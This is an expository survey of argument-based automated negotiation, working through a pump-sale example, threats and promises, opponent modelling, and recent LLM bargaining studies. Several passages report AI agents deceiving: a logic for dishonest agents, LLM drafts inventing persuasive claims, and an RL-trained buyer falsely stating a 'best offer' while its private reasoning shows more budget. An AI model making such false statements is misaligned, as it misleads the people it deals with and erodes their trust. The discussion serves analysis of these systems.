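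The program's check for appeals to self-interest is too strict. The program never makes such an appeal to an agent that it believes draws every conclusion from its own beliefs, on the assumption that such an agent already knows its own interests. But an agent can reason flawlessly and still lack facts, as the pump buyer would if it had never heard of certificate 212.

All six rules depend on the speaker's beliefs about the hearer, which can be incomplete or wrong. Rahwan (2004), in *Interest-based Negotiation in Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore overstates the problem a little in objecting that the rules require complete knowledge of the other side's state of mind. But gaps in those beliefs do prevent the speaker from constructing some arguments. If an agent in the program can't infer that its opponent wants something, it concludes that the opponent doesn't want it. A pump seller built this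 way would never mention the coating to a buyer that hadn't shown any interest in coatings. Rahwan also points out that agents may refuse for reasons other than a conflict of goals, such as being unwilling to help.

### Threats measured in utility

Sarvapali Ramchurn and colleagues replaced the ranking of goals with numerical values. In their framework, as Rahwan describes it, the speaker must believe three things about the hearer before it threatens:

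1. The hearer prefers the present state to accepting the proposal.
2. The hearer prefers the present state to the one the threat would bring about.
3. The hearer prefers accepting the proposal to suffering the threat.

The seller's threat to sell pump 40 elsewhere can sway the buyer only after the buyer has seen the certificate, and these conditions reflect that. Before then, the buyer would rather lose the pump than pay 760 euros, so the third condition fails. Afterwards, all three conditions hold and the threat becomes a candidate to send.

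The seller can't see the buyer's preferences, so it has to estimate them. Making the threat reveals part of that estimate, because the buyer learns that the seller expects it to mind losing the pump.

### Reporting a plan

An agent can avoid modelling the other side in such detail by explaining its own needs. The picture agent did this when it asked for a nail and sent the plan that required it. The planner has already produced the plan, so the agent only has to copy out the relevant steps.

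Fariba Sadri, Francesca Toni and Paolo Torroni turned this into explicit rules, which Rahwan sets out. Each agent stores its plan as a list of actions and the resources they require. If another agent challenges its request for a resource, the requesting agent must reply with its goal, its plan, and the resources it still lacks.

The other agent can use this information to look for a different plan. Suppose a factory wants to install a pump, and plans to lift it with a hoist and tighten the pipe joints with a large wrench. It has the wrench and asks a neighbouring workshop for the hoist. The workshop needs its hoist and lacks a wrench. Under the rules, the workshop searches for another way to install the pump that uses neither tool. If it knows that a forklift and pipe clamps would do, it can suggest them, keep its hoist, and ask for the wrench in return. If it can't find such a plan, it refuses.

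If the factory had only asked for the hoist, the workshop would not have seen the factory's plan and could not have improved it. But the factory has also revealed that its new pump isn't running yet, which a less friendly neighbour could exploit. Rahwan similarly objects that the model of Parsons and colleagues requires agents to send complete plans with their proposals, which competitors would be unwise to do.

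One remedy is to reveal information gradually. *Minimally intrusive negotiating agents for resource sharing* (Sadri, Toni and Torroni, 2003) divides a negotiation into stages. Each new stage makes a deal more likely but requires the agents to disclose more, and they move on only if the previous stage has failed. In the first stage, an agent requests a resource for a period of time and the other accepts or refuses. In the second, the other agent may propose swapping periods instead of refusing. Later stages can also involve changes of plan.

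In one example, two agents share a machine. Agent y has it from time 10 to 15, and agent x has it from 15 to 20. Each has a job that takes five units of time. Agent x must finish by 15, but y can do its job at any time between 10 and 20. If x asks for the machine from 10 to 15, y has to refuse in the first stage, because giving up that period would leave it without a machine. In the second stage, y offers the period from 10 to 15 in return for the period from 15 to 20, and x accepts. The agents reach this agreement in three messages, without either saying what its job is for.

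The researchers call this a "blind deal". It works because y can calculate from its own schedule which period it would accept in exchange. In the hoist case, the workshop would not have learned from any swap of periods that the factory could use a forklift.

### Attacking a goal

An agent can also look for weaknesses in the other side's goals. *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003), the source of the plan for a conference trip to Sydney, argues that goals need different arguments from beliefs because a goal can't be false. If a buyer wants a green car because he likes green, a seller can't prove him wrong. She can only try to show that the goal lacks a good reason, is out of reach, or won't achieve what he hopes.

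Rahwan and colleagues therefore record three kinds of support for a goal: the beliefs that justify it, the subgoals that achieve it, and the higher goals it serves. For the trip, they write

⟨({presentPaper}, {confInSyd}, {buyTicket, arrangeAccomm}) : goSyd⟩

The three pairs of curly brackets hold the higher goal, the justifying belief and the subgoals, in that order. Another agent that knows this structure can go through it and generate eight kinds of attack:

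| What the attack disputes | Example | Effect if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the goal is justified | The organisers have cancelled the conference | The agent drops the trip unless it has another justification |
| | A conference isn't a sufficient reason to travel | The same |
| | The conference is also a reason to stay and help students with their presentations | The agent chooses the more important goal |
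| Whether it is achievable | There is no money for a ticket | The agent finds another way to get a ticket or drops the trip |
| | A ticket and a room aren't enough | The agent finds a complete plan or drops the trip |
| | The ticket would use up the money for buying the conference proceedings | The agent chooses between the two goals or finds a plan that allows both |
| Whether it is useful | Going to Sydney won't help to present the paper | The agent shows how it helps, or the trip loses support |
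| | The agent could present the paper in Perth | The agent compares the two plans |

Only some of these attacks remove the goal. Others give the agent a new comparison, and it may still choose Sydney. Rahwan and colleagues assume that the agent weighs the costs of the plans against the value of the goals, but they don't give the details.

The attacks also need different evidence. The claim that the organisers have cancelled the conference is factual, so the agent can weigh it like the claim about the coating. But there is no objective test of whether a conference is a sufficient reason to travel. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that authority should settle it, as when a head of department refuses to pay for a trip unless the conference has accepted the paper.

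An agent that doesn't know why the other side wants something can ask. The protocol has separate questions about a goal's justification, plan and purpose. In the main example, a car buyer wants a station wagon for $10,000, and the seller rejects the price. The seller asks what the wagon is for, and the buyer replies that he wants a big car. She points out that modern sedans are big too. He asks for a sedan at $10,000, and she accepts.

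If the buyer doubts that sedans are big enough, the seller has no good way to respond. In this version of the protocol, an agent can defend a challenged claim about how to reach a goal only by appealing to its authority. A car seller has no authority over her customers, so the protocol should let her give measurements.

An argument of this kind can have a large effect on the value of a deal. Suppose the seller has asked why the pump buyer wants a coating, and learns that the pump has to withstand salt water. It can then offer pump 41, which has no coating, for 700 euros with delivery in five days, and argue that its bronze housing resists salt water just as well. If the buyer is convinced, it should give pump 41 the full score of 1 for the housing instead of 0.4. The offer rises from 0.595 to

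U = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.775

which is better than the 0.684 for pump 40 with its certificate. The buyer doesn't need to be certain. Pump 41 is the better deal if the buyer's credence in the claim about bronze is above about 0.49. The seller's argument has corrected the buyer's utility function, which had rewarded a coating when the buyer really wanted protection from salt water.

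### Giving a reason for a rejection

The seller of pump 41 had to ask for the buyer's purpose. It would have learned something similar if the buyer had explained why it rejected pump 40. Kraus and colleagues' rules for using counterexamples and appeals to prevailing practice also depend on such an explanation, since they apply only when the hearer has named the goal that keeps it from agreeing.

Van Veenen and Prakken's *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation* gives the proposer a move called "why-reject". The other side can answer by claiming that the offer is unacceptable, or it can leave the negotiation. The proposer may ask for reasons for that claim and dispute them. Neither side may make a new offer while either has a relevant move left in this argument. Afterwards, every new offer must be consistent with what both sides are still committed to.

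In their example, Olga offers Paul a Peugeot for 10,000. If he gives no reasons, she learns only that he has refused it, so she goes on to offer a Renault with a stereo for 8,000, which he also refuses, and finally an Audi, which he accepts. With the new move, she can find out that he doesn't want a French car. If she concedes the point, the protocol bars her from offering the Renault.

Paul's opening claim, that a Peugeot for 10,000 is unacceptable, rules out only the offer he has already refused. His reason, "No French cars", is more useful because it rules out a whole group of offers, including ones Olga hasn't thought of yet.

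Olga can also dispute Paul's reason. He says that French cars are unsafe and cites a car magazine. She replies that the magazine is German and that German car magazines are usually biased against French cars. He answers that this one has a very good reputation, but he can't support that when she challenges it. He gives up his objection, so she can offer a French car again.

Van Veenen and Prakken proved that their protocol never increases the maximum number of negotiation moves needed to reach a given deal, and sometimes reduces it. However, they don't count the moves in the argument about reasons. Without reasons, Paul and Olga agree on the Audi in seven messages. If she asks for his reason, concedes it and then offers the Audi, they need ten. Asking adds five messages and each unsuitable offer she avoids saves two, so asking shortens the conversation only if she avoids at least three. A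 dealer with many French cars could save a lot of time by asking, but one with a single Renault might as well offer it.

How precisely the buyer states its reason also matters. Suppose the pump buyer says it won't pay more than 740 euros for pump 40. If the seller concedes this, it can't offer the pump at 760 euros again while the buyer stands by its limit, even though the buyer would pay up to 827 euros after seeing the certificate. If the buyer says instead that it doubts the housing has a coating, the seller knows what evidence to send, though a dishonest seller could use the same information to decide what to lie about.

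The rule that offers must respect conceded or successfully defended reasons gives buyers an incentive to exaggerate. A buyer could claim to dislike every pump above 700 euros to bar higher offers. The seller may challenge this claim, but it can hardly refute a statement about what the buyer likes. The rule is harder to exploit when reasons depend on facts, such as the safety of French cars.

### Arguments the sender doesn't believe

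The process described so far lets an agent add an argument to its list without believing it. Researchers have taken several positions on whether the agent should be allowed to send such an argument.

Rahwan and colleagues' protocol requires an agent to believe whatever it asserts. Outsiders cannot verify this, just as they cannot verify FIPA's condition for informing. Van Veenen and Prakken avoid this problem because their rules refer only to public behaviour. Olga may call the magazine biased without believing it, but she must keep her commitments consistent and may have to defend the claim.

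Kraus and colleagues assume that agents may be untruthful. Their threat rule tests whether the hearer would find the threat credible, but not whether the speaker intends to carry it out, so the digger could threaten the lens as a bluff. In the framework of Ramchurn and colleagues, the hearer uses its trust in the speaker to judge whether a threat or promise is a bluff.

Sakama, Son and Pontelli, in *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation among Dishonest Agents*, show how to encode intentionally false or inaccurate information in an agent's knowledge base, so that the agent can use it to get the outcome it wants.

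These positions partly address different questions. Van Veenen and Prakken want rules that an outsider can enforce. A company that builds its own agent can also delete any candidate argument with a premise the agent considers false. It may have good commercial reasons to do so if it will deal with the same customers again.

Such a filter needs one exception, because an agent can honestly argue from premises that only the hearer accepts, provided that it says so. Suppose a buyer trusts a magazine that the seller considers worthless, and the magazine recommends pump 40. The seller can truthfully write that the buyer's preferred magazine recommends the pump, but would mislead the buyer by adding that the recommendation proves the pump is good.

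### Drafts written by language models

A language-model agent usually has no separate list of rules and conditions, and it devises an argument as it writes the sentence expressing it. It can therefore produce arguments that no designer anticipated, but nothing in this process guarantees that it believes the premises or that anyone has evidence for them. The instructions in Sadab and colleagues' lottery tournament ruled out deception, yet requesters could make up the people they were raising money for.

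A designer can restore the conditions by separating the choice of argument from its wording, as He He, Derek Chen and colleagues did for offers. A program would choose the argument by applying rules like those above to a store of verified facts, and the language model would only put it into a sentence. The model may still invent details to make the sentence persuasive, so the program also needs to check the finished draft.

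Suppose the seller's model writes that certificate 212 shows the pump has a coating, that the pump will last ten years in salt water, and that two other factories want it. The checker splits the draft into claims and compares each with the seller's records:

| Claim in the draft | Seller's records | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate 212 shows that the pump has a coating | The certificate is on file | Keep |
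| The pump will last ten years in salt water | No test result | Delete, or find evidence |
| Two other factories want the pump | One enquiry | Change "two" to "one" |

The last claim makes the threat to sell elsewhere credible, so the buyer has as much reason to care whether it is true as to care about the coating. The claim is easy to overlook because it seems to be about other customers rather than the pump.

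Comparing claims with records one by one won't catch every bad argument. If certificate 212 names an older model, the draft may quote it accurately and still mislead the buyer. A program could catch this by storing known objections along with the facts and computing whether the seller's argument still holds against them. Cheng and colleagues did this for software requirements. The program would then withhold the argument about the coating until the seller found the laboratory's notice that it had reissued the certificate.

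The same computation could help a dishonest seller. If the program included only the objections that the buyer is likely to know, it would identify flawed arguments that the buyer probably couldn't refute. Whether the check makes an agent more honest depends on whose knowledge the designer includes.

Both checks also rely on a model to extract the claims correctly, and the model may miss a claim that the draft only implies. People would have to compare a sample of drafts with the seller's records to find out how often this happens. The same comparison would give the rate of invented claims, or the share of factual claims that the records don't support. This rate is two out of three in the draft above. Researchers who measure it should include sellers with poor goods, since an agent selling a coated pump at a low price has little reason to invent anything.

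## Choosing when to argue and which argument to send

After the buyer turns down 760 euros, the pump seller could send the certificate, make an unsupported claim about the coating, or threaten to sell elsewhere. It could also repeat its offer without comment or lower the price. An argument is worth sending only if its advantage over the best other move outweighs the drawbacks of sending it.

### What the certificate is worth to the seller

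Let V(a) be the profit the seller expects if it sends argument a, and V₀ the most it can expect without arguing. The seller should send a if

V(a) − V₀ > P + D + T

P is the cost of producing the argument, such as a laboratory's fee or computing time. D is the expected loss from the information the argument reveals, and T is the expected loss from damaged trust.

With delivery in four days, the buyer's price limit is 712 + 144c euros, where c is the buyer's credence in the coating. Showing the certificate raises this limit from 740.80 to 827.20 euros, so it is worth at most 86.40 euros to the seller. A bare claim is worth at most about 10 euros.

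Suppose the seller's own lowest price is 700 euros and it knows the buyer's limit. Before costs, its options are:

| Seller's move | Buyer's limit | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 760 euros and say nothing | 740.80 | 0 |
| Lower the price to 740.80 | 740.80 | 40.80 |
| Claim a coating and ask for 751 | 751.27 | 51 |
| Show the certificate and stay at 760 | 827.20 | 60 |
| Show the certificate and ask for 827.20 | 827.20 | 127.20 |

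The seller gets the full 86.40 euros only if it also raises its price to the new limit. If it keeps the price at 760, showing the certificate earns it just 19.20 euros more than conceding would, and small costs can cancel that gain. Suppose the laboratory charges 15 euros for a copy, and the certificate names the manufacturer, which creates a 10% chance that the buyer will go there instead. At 760 euros the seller then expects 0.9 × 60 − 15 = 39 euros, slightly less than it would get by conceding. At 800 euros it expects 75 and should show the certificate.

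The order of the moves matters too. If the seller drops to 740 euros before sending the certificate, the buyer can accept at once and the certificate earns the seller nothing. If the buyer would take a missing certificate as a bad sign, not sending it lowers the buyer's limit to 719.20 euros, which makes the certificate worth up to 108 euros.

A misleading certificate raises the buyer's limit by the same 86.40 euros as a genuine one, so a dishonest seller's decision depends mostly on T. Suppose the buyer has an even chance of finding out and would then ignore all the seller's certificates. If the seller expects to sell the buyer coated pumps twice more, and a believed certificate would add 86.40 euros to each sale, the expected loss is 0.5 × 2 × 86.40 = 86.40 euros. This equals the gain from the misleading certificate, before counting any refund. A seller that doesn't expect to meet the buyer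 again has no future sales to lose, so it lacks this reason to be honest.

### From appeals to threats

An agent rarely has all these numbers, so designers have looked for simpler rules. Kraus and colleagues have the agent try arguments in a fixed order, from weak to strong. It begins with appeals, for example to prevailing practice or to the hearer's own interests. If the hearer still refuses, it promises a reward, and it uses threats last.

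The order makes sense given what the speaker can lose by using each kind of argument. An appeal risks little whether or not it works. If a promise works, the speaker must keep it or lose trust. If a threat works, the speaker doesn't have to carry it out, but if the hearer refuses, the speaker must either do so, perhaps harming itself, or lose credibility. Even a successful threat gives the hearer a reason to look for another partner.

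A fixed order has drawbacks, however. Each failed attempt uses up a turn, which matters near a deadline. A hearer that knows the order can also exploit it by refusing every appeal until the promises come. And an argument's strength depends on the hearer as well as the type of argument. The threat to sell the pump elsewhere has almost no force against a buyer that doubts the coating, so the certificate is a much stronger argument for that buyer.

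Ramchurn, Jennings and Sierra (2003), in *Persuasive negotiation for autonomous agents*, let the choice depend on trust and utility instead. In simplified form, their rules are:

- If trust is low and the proposal is worth a lot to the sender, send a strong argument, such as a threat.
- If trust is high and the proposal is worth little to the sender, send a weak argument, such as an appeal.

A strong argument can harm a relationship, so it does less damage where there is little trust to lose. By these rules, the seller shouldn't threaten a regular customer over 20 euros but might threaten a stranger over a large order. The two rules give no clear answer when a valued customer is negotiating a large order, which is probably when a seller would most want advice. Low trust can also make a threat less effective, because the hearer may not believe it.

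### Adding the speaker's credibility

Mariela Morveli-Espinoza builds that last point into a formula in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2021). Earlier work by Leila Amgoud and Henri Prade had measured the strength of a threat or promise by the importance of the hearer's goal and the certainty of the beliefs behind it. Morveli-Espinoza adds the state of that goal and the credibility of the speaker:

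strength = (importance + effectiveness)/2 × (reputation − threshold)

*Effectiveness* takes one of five values from 0 to 1, depending on how far the hearer has got with the goal, from wanting it to carrying out a plan for it. *Reputation* measures how reliably the speaker has carried out its threats and promises. The *threshold* is the lowest reputation the hearer finds credible, below which none of the speaker's arguments will convince it.

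In the chapter's example, a passenger missed an international flight because of a schedule change. The passenger's agent wants the full fare back, and the airline's agent offers 20%. The passenger's agent can threaten never to fly with the airline again, which would hurt the airline's financial goals, or to attack it on social media, which would cost it an award for its frequent-flyer programme. Both goals matter equally to the airline, but it has already met its financial targets and is still trying to win the award, so the passenger's agent should threaten the social media attack.

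Suppose both goals have an importance of 0.8, reputation is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. If effectiveness is 0 for the financial goal and 0.75 for the award, the formula gives strengths of 0.12 and 0.23. The ranking is right, but a threat against a goal that the airline has already achieved should have no strength. It scores 0.12 because the formula averages importance and effectiveness, whereas multiplying them would give zero.

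The credibility term is 0.3 for both threats because the speaker and the hearer are the same, so it can't change which threat ranks higher. It only affects whether the agent should argue at all. To help the agent choose between threats, credibility would have to vary with the argument. For example, the airline can be fairly sure that a passenger is able to stop buying tickets, but it may doubt that one passenger could ruin its reputation.

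Morveli-Espinoza tested the formula in simulation against agents that used importance alone. Each run had 1,000 encounters between two agents that used the same method. The agents could generate 10, 25, 50 or 100 arguments, with ten runs for each number. In the experiment the chapter reports, every agent had a reputation of 0.8, and the program drew new thresholds at random between 0 and 1 for each encounter. Agents that used the new formula reached more agreements and exchanged fewer arguments.

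Part of this advantage may come from avoiding difficult cases. The new agents negotiated only if the proposer was credible, and a reputation of 0.8 exceeds a random threshold about 80% of the time. They therefore skipped around a fifth of the encounters, presumably those in which arguing was least likely to work. Skipping these is sensible, but the simulation doesn't separate its effect from that of choosing better arguments.

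### What an opponent model has to contain

All these methods require an estimate of what the other side thinks. The pump seller could put the value of its certificate at 86.40 euros only because it knew that the buyer's credence was 0.2. Other buyers could reject the same offer with very different beliefs:

| Buyer's credence before the certificate | After it | Rise in the buyer's limit |
|---|---|---|
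| 0.02 | 0.25 | 33 euros |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 86 euros |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 27 euros |

The certificate is most useful when the buyer's belief in the claim is between 0.02 and 0.80. At 0.80, the buyer already believes the claim and may have rejected 760 euros only to get a lower price. At 0.02, the buyer is so doubtful that even a certificate leaves it unconvinced.

An arguing agent's opponent model has to cover the other side's beliefs, the objections it might raise and the evidence that would answer them, as well as the deals it likes. Kraus and colleagues point out that the agent can use the hearer's reaction to each argument to correct this model, so even a failed appeal can be useful.

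Learning from reactions takes several rounds, though, and a negotiation may be nearly over before the model is useful. Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis (2021), in *Arguing and negotiating using incomplete negotiators profiles*, instead describe an agent that starts with a set of possible opponents and looks for arguments that would convince all of them.

### Preparing for several possible buyers

The model of the opponent has three parts. The *fixed part* contains arguments and attacks that the agent is sure the other side has in mind. The *uncertain part* contains those it is unsure about. The *control part* contains arguments that the agent itself could send. The agent can be uncertain in three ways:

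- It may not know whether the other side has a certain argument.
- It may know the direction of an attack but not whether the other side recognises it.
- It may know that two arguments conflict but not which one attacks the other, or whether each attacks the other.

A *profile* is one way of settling all these uncertainties. Dimopoulos and colleagues give an abstract example with arguments named by letters, which fits the pump if the letters have these meanings:

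| Argument | What the seller knows about the buyer |
|---|---|
| X. The pump will get the production line running | This would be the buyer's reason to accept the offer |
| B. The housing will rust | The buyer believes this, but may not count it against X |
| E. The price is over budget | The buyer may or may not think this. If it does, E attacks X |
| K. Management can release more money | The buyer believes this. K conflicts with E if the buyer has E, but the direction is unknown |

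The seller also has two control arguments. D is the certificate, which attacks B. F is an offer to accept payment in instalments, which attacks E.

If the buyer doesn't have E, there are two profiles, because B may or may not attack X. If it has E, there are six, because in each of those two cases E may attack K, K may attack E, or each may attack the other. That makes eight profiles.

The buyer accepts X if at least one *stable extension* contains it. This is a set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together attack every argument outside the set. Going through the eight profiles gives these results:

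| What the seller sends with X | Profiles in which the buyer accepts X |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 8 |
| The offer of instalments (F) | 4 of 8 |
| The certificate (D) | 6 of 8 |
| Both | 8 of 8 |

The seller therefore sends both. Larger cases have too many combinations to check by hand, so the agent uses a solver for logical formulas. The solver looks for a set of control arguments that gives every profile a stable extension containing X.

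The whole procedure for making an offer has five steps:

1. The agent picks the best remaining offer according to its own arguments.
2. It looks for a reason that would support this offer in the other side's eyes.
3. If that reason holds in every profile, the agent sends the offer and the reason.
4. If not, it looks for control arguments that make the reason hold in every profile, and sends those as well.
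5. If it finds none, it tries another reason. When it runs out of reasons, it drops the offer and lets the other side propose.

The reason an agent gives in the second step need not be the one that motivates it. A car dealer may want to sell a luxury SUV because of the high commission, but would do better to mention the smooth ride. An agent that refuses an offer must send its reasons, and the proposer uses them to move arguments and attacks from the uncertain part of its model to the fixed part.

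Sending enough arguments for every profile can reveal more than necessary. In the example, the real opponent has E, and E and K attack each other, so D alone would have been enough. The method also ignores the drawbacks of sending an argument, but F would make the pump seller wait for part of its money. A seller that thought the budget objection unlikely might reasonably send only the certificate and offer instalments only if needed. To decide this, it would need a probability for each profile as well as the list of profiles.

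The method can also lead the seller to drop an offer that the buyer would have accepted. Suppose the buyer has no objection to X, but the seller has neither D nor F. The seller sees five profiles in which X would fail, so it drops the offer. The buyer could propose the same deal, but may hold back because it is equally unsure about the seller. Dimopoulos and colleagues present a proof that their agents find an agreement whenever one is possible, but they seem to overlook this case. They mention that the solver could instead look for arguments that work in as many profiles as possible, and leave this to future work.

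### How often the prepared arguments worked

Dimopoulos and colleagues tested the method on random sets of arguments. Each agent had 40 arguments, six of which supported offers. Most experiments consisted of 600 negotiations, with four levels of uncertainty and three degrees of overlap between the two agents' arguments.

Without control arguments, the agents reached agreement in at most 40% of negotiations. In one series with control arguments, they agreed in 55% to 82%. The gain depended on how many control arguments the agents had and how many objections each one could answer. In a series with four possible offers, the agents agreed in 23% of negotiations with no control arguments, 49% with three that could answer few objections, and 78% with six that could answer many.

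Knowledge of the opponent mattered just as much. Agents reached agreement in 88% of negotiations with complete knowledge, but in only 29% at the highest level of uncertainty. An agent's uncertainty doesn't change which deals the other side would accept, so many of the lost agreements must have been possible. Uncertainty about attacks did more harm than uncertainty about arguments. The agreement rate also rose from 50% to 85% as the share of arguments the agents had in common grew from a quarter to three quarters.

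In another test, the opponent had arguments that were missing from the agent's model. Even when half as many arguments were missing as were in the model, the agents reached agreement in 42% to 78% of negotiations, depending on their control arguments.

The experimental conditions favoured persuasion. An agent that receives control arguments adds them to its own beliefs without checking them, and in these experiments only other control arguments could attack them. A buyer of this kind could object that the certificate names an older model only if that objection was itself a control argument. The models of the opponent were sometimes incomplete, but they never contained an argument or attack that the opponent lacked. The tests also measured how often agents agreed, not who got the better deal. They support the narrower conclusion that an agent gains a lot from preparing answers to likely objections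 if it knows roughly what those objections are and the other side will believe its answers.

### Language models that know what the other side wants

In Dimopoulos and colleagues' method, a program uses the opponent model directly to choose each message. A language-model agent may know just as much about its opponent but not use that knowledge. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tested this in a negotiation over a car purchase in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026).

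A buyer and a seller, both run by the model Qwen3-235B, bargained over ten terms, including price, delivery, colour, warranty and trade-in value. Each had a private utility function with random weights. In some conditions, one or both agents received a summary that ranked the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible. This should allow profitable trades. For example, if a luxury interior is critical to the buyer and the seller loses little utility by supplying one, the seller can ask for a higher price in return.

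There were 100 negotiations in each condition. The utilities below are averages over completed deals, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal. The last two columns count each failed negotiation as 0:

| Who had the summary | Buyer | Seller | No deal | Buyer, counting failures | Seller, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
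| Buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Informing the seller didn't help the seller. In completed deals, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse, though chance could explain the seller's drop. The buyer's gain disappears when failed negotiations are counted, because more negotiations failed when the seller was informed. Every failure was a waste, since the researchers set each agent's walk-away point at the worst contract it could sign.

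The agents had understood the summaries. The researchers used a language model to compare the preferences mentioned in each agent's written reasoning with the other side's five most important ones. By the middle of the negotiation, more than about 70% of the informed agents' statements named one of these five and got its direction right. So the agents had this information when they chose their offers.

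Cosentino and colleagues then examined the offers turn by turn. Sellers tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers held back. An agent that made such a concession usually gained nothing on its own most important terms in the same offer. When the two sides wanted different options for a feature such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers that gave way on the model or the interior got almost the same price as those that didn't, with an average difference of less than 1,000 dollars.

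In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

They also tried a template that required both agents, before each offer, to name a term they would concede, a term they wanted in return, and a package combining the two. With both sides informed, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to being efficient. (A deal is efficient if no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other.) In one example, the buyer and the seller each proposed a sensible package, but the packages were incompatible.

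With 100 negotiations per condition, the rise in failures could be due to chance, so the template may have been useless rather than harmful. Both agents used it, so the experiment also can't show whether using it would help an agent against an opponent that didn't.

A designer could connect the opponent model to the offers more directly. The language model would estimate the other side's priorities, and a program would search the packages the other side would probably accept for the one that gives its own side the most. Cosentino and colleagues suggest searching over whole sequences of offers or training a model on complete negotiations.

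### A buyer trained on its own bargains

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already trained a model on complete negotiations in the simpler setting of a single price. Their paper, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, as a buyer. *Reinforcement learning* lets a model try many actions and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The rewards are verifiable because a program calculates them from the final price, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

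The buyer had a secret budget B and the seller a secret cost C. If they agreed on a price p, the buyer's reward was

(B − p) / |B − C|

When a worthwhile deal existed, the reward was 1 if the buyer got the product at cost and 0 if it spent its whole budget. Walking away also earned 0. Offering more than the budget or breaking the message format earned −1. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software prevented it from selling below cost. Each side had at most six turns.

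The buyer trained on 802 Amazon products over 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each. At first, it made opening offers close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower, then so low that sellers walked away. After about 20 rounds, it raised its opening offers a little and more negotiations ended in a deal. From round 30 it lowered them again, but about 90% of feasible negotiations still ended in a deal.

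On 128 new products, with the same type of seller, the results were:

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals | Share of the available gain in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the untrained models. The trained buyer also beat it when both negotiated with a GPT-5.4 seller, earning an average reward of 0.41 against 0.18, although it closed fewer deals (75% against 91%). The trained buyer stayed ahead when sellers begged, insulted the buyer or refused to concede. The size of its lead against insulting sellers is uncertain because Liu and colleagues give two different rewards for GPT-5.4 there, 0.13 and 0.23, but both are well below the trained buyer's 0.50.

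One product was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and said this was its maximum, and the seller accepted. After training, the buyer opened at $10, went up to $25, and then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted this offer as well.

The trained buyer's statement was false. The buyer could have paid another 26 dollars, and had just noted in its private reasoning that the seller's price of 35 was within its budget. The seller was also bluffing when it said it couldn't go below 30. The reward encourages such statements because it measures the gain from a deal and leaves out T, the harm from lost trust. If the buyer dealt with the same shop every week, the shop would learn to ignore its "best offer".

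### Different tasks and different tests

The two studies may seem to disagree about whether language models can bargain strategically, but they tested different things:

| | Cosentino and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents bargained over | Ten terms | Price only |
| What researchers changed | Information and instructions in the prompt | The model itself, by training |
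| What an agent knew about the other side | In some conditions, its ranked preferences | Nothing about its secret limit |
| Main measures | Each side's utility, efficiency and trades between terms | The buyer's share of the gain and the rate of deals |

When a deal covers only price, one side's gain is the other's loss, and a buyer can do very well by opening low and conceding slowly. The car purchase also rewards an agent for finding and trading terms that matter more to one side than to the other. Liu and colleagues didn't test this skill, so their trained buyer might hold out for a low price and still give away the interior it wanted. To find out, researchers could train a model on complete ten-term negotiations and check whether it starts getting something in return for its concessions.

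Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price depended heavily on the first price mentioned. The other study supports them on this point, because its buyer learned through trial and error to open very low, which is how an agent would take advantage of opponents influenced by the first price.

Liu and colleagues credit the later improvement to "sophisticated" persuasion, because opening offers fell again while most negotiations still ended in a deal. But the buyer could also have learned a better sequence of prices, which a proposal-only agent could follow too. To separate the two explanations, researchers could replay the trained buyer's offers with neutral text. If the sellers conceded just as much, the wording would have contributed little.

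Neither study gave the agents evidence like the pump certificate. When the trained buyer called 30 dollars its best offer, the seller couldn't check whether that was true. Flattering wording shouldn't change the pump buyer's credence the way the certificate does, but it might still influence a language model.

Researchers could measure these effects separately by having the seller present the same pump with and without the certificate, in plain and in persuasive language. A good buyer's limit would rise with the certificate and stay the same when only the wording changed. The results would also help the seller choose what to send. A copy of the certificate could be worth the laboratory's fee if the buyer responded mostly to evidence, but the seller could save the money if the buyer responded mostly to wording.

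## Measured gains and costs compared with proposals alone

The certificate can raise the pump seller's profit, but that shows a gain for only one side in one sale. To find out whether agents that argue do better in general, researchers have to run them and proposal-only agents on the same problems and choose what to measure.

### Choosing a measure

Suppose pump 40 does have a coating, and compare a seller that only makes offers with one that also shows the certificate. The outcome depends on the lowest price the seller can accept:

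| Seller's lowest price | Method | Outcome | Buyer's utility | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 euros | Proposals only | Deal at 740 | 0.745 | 40 |
| 700 euros | Certificate | Deal at 760 | 0.72 | 60 |
| 750 euros | Proposals only | No deal | 0.60 | 0 |
| 750 euros | Certificate | Deal at 760 | 0.72 | 10 |

The utilities are based on what the buyer actually gets from a coated pump, regardless of what it expected. If the seller can go down to 700 euros, the agents reach a deal with or without the certificate, which only moves 20 euros from the buyer to the seller. If the seller needs 750 euros, the agents reach a deal only with the certificate, and both benefit.

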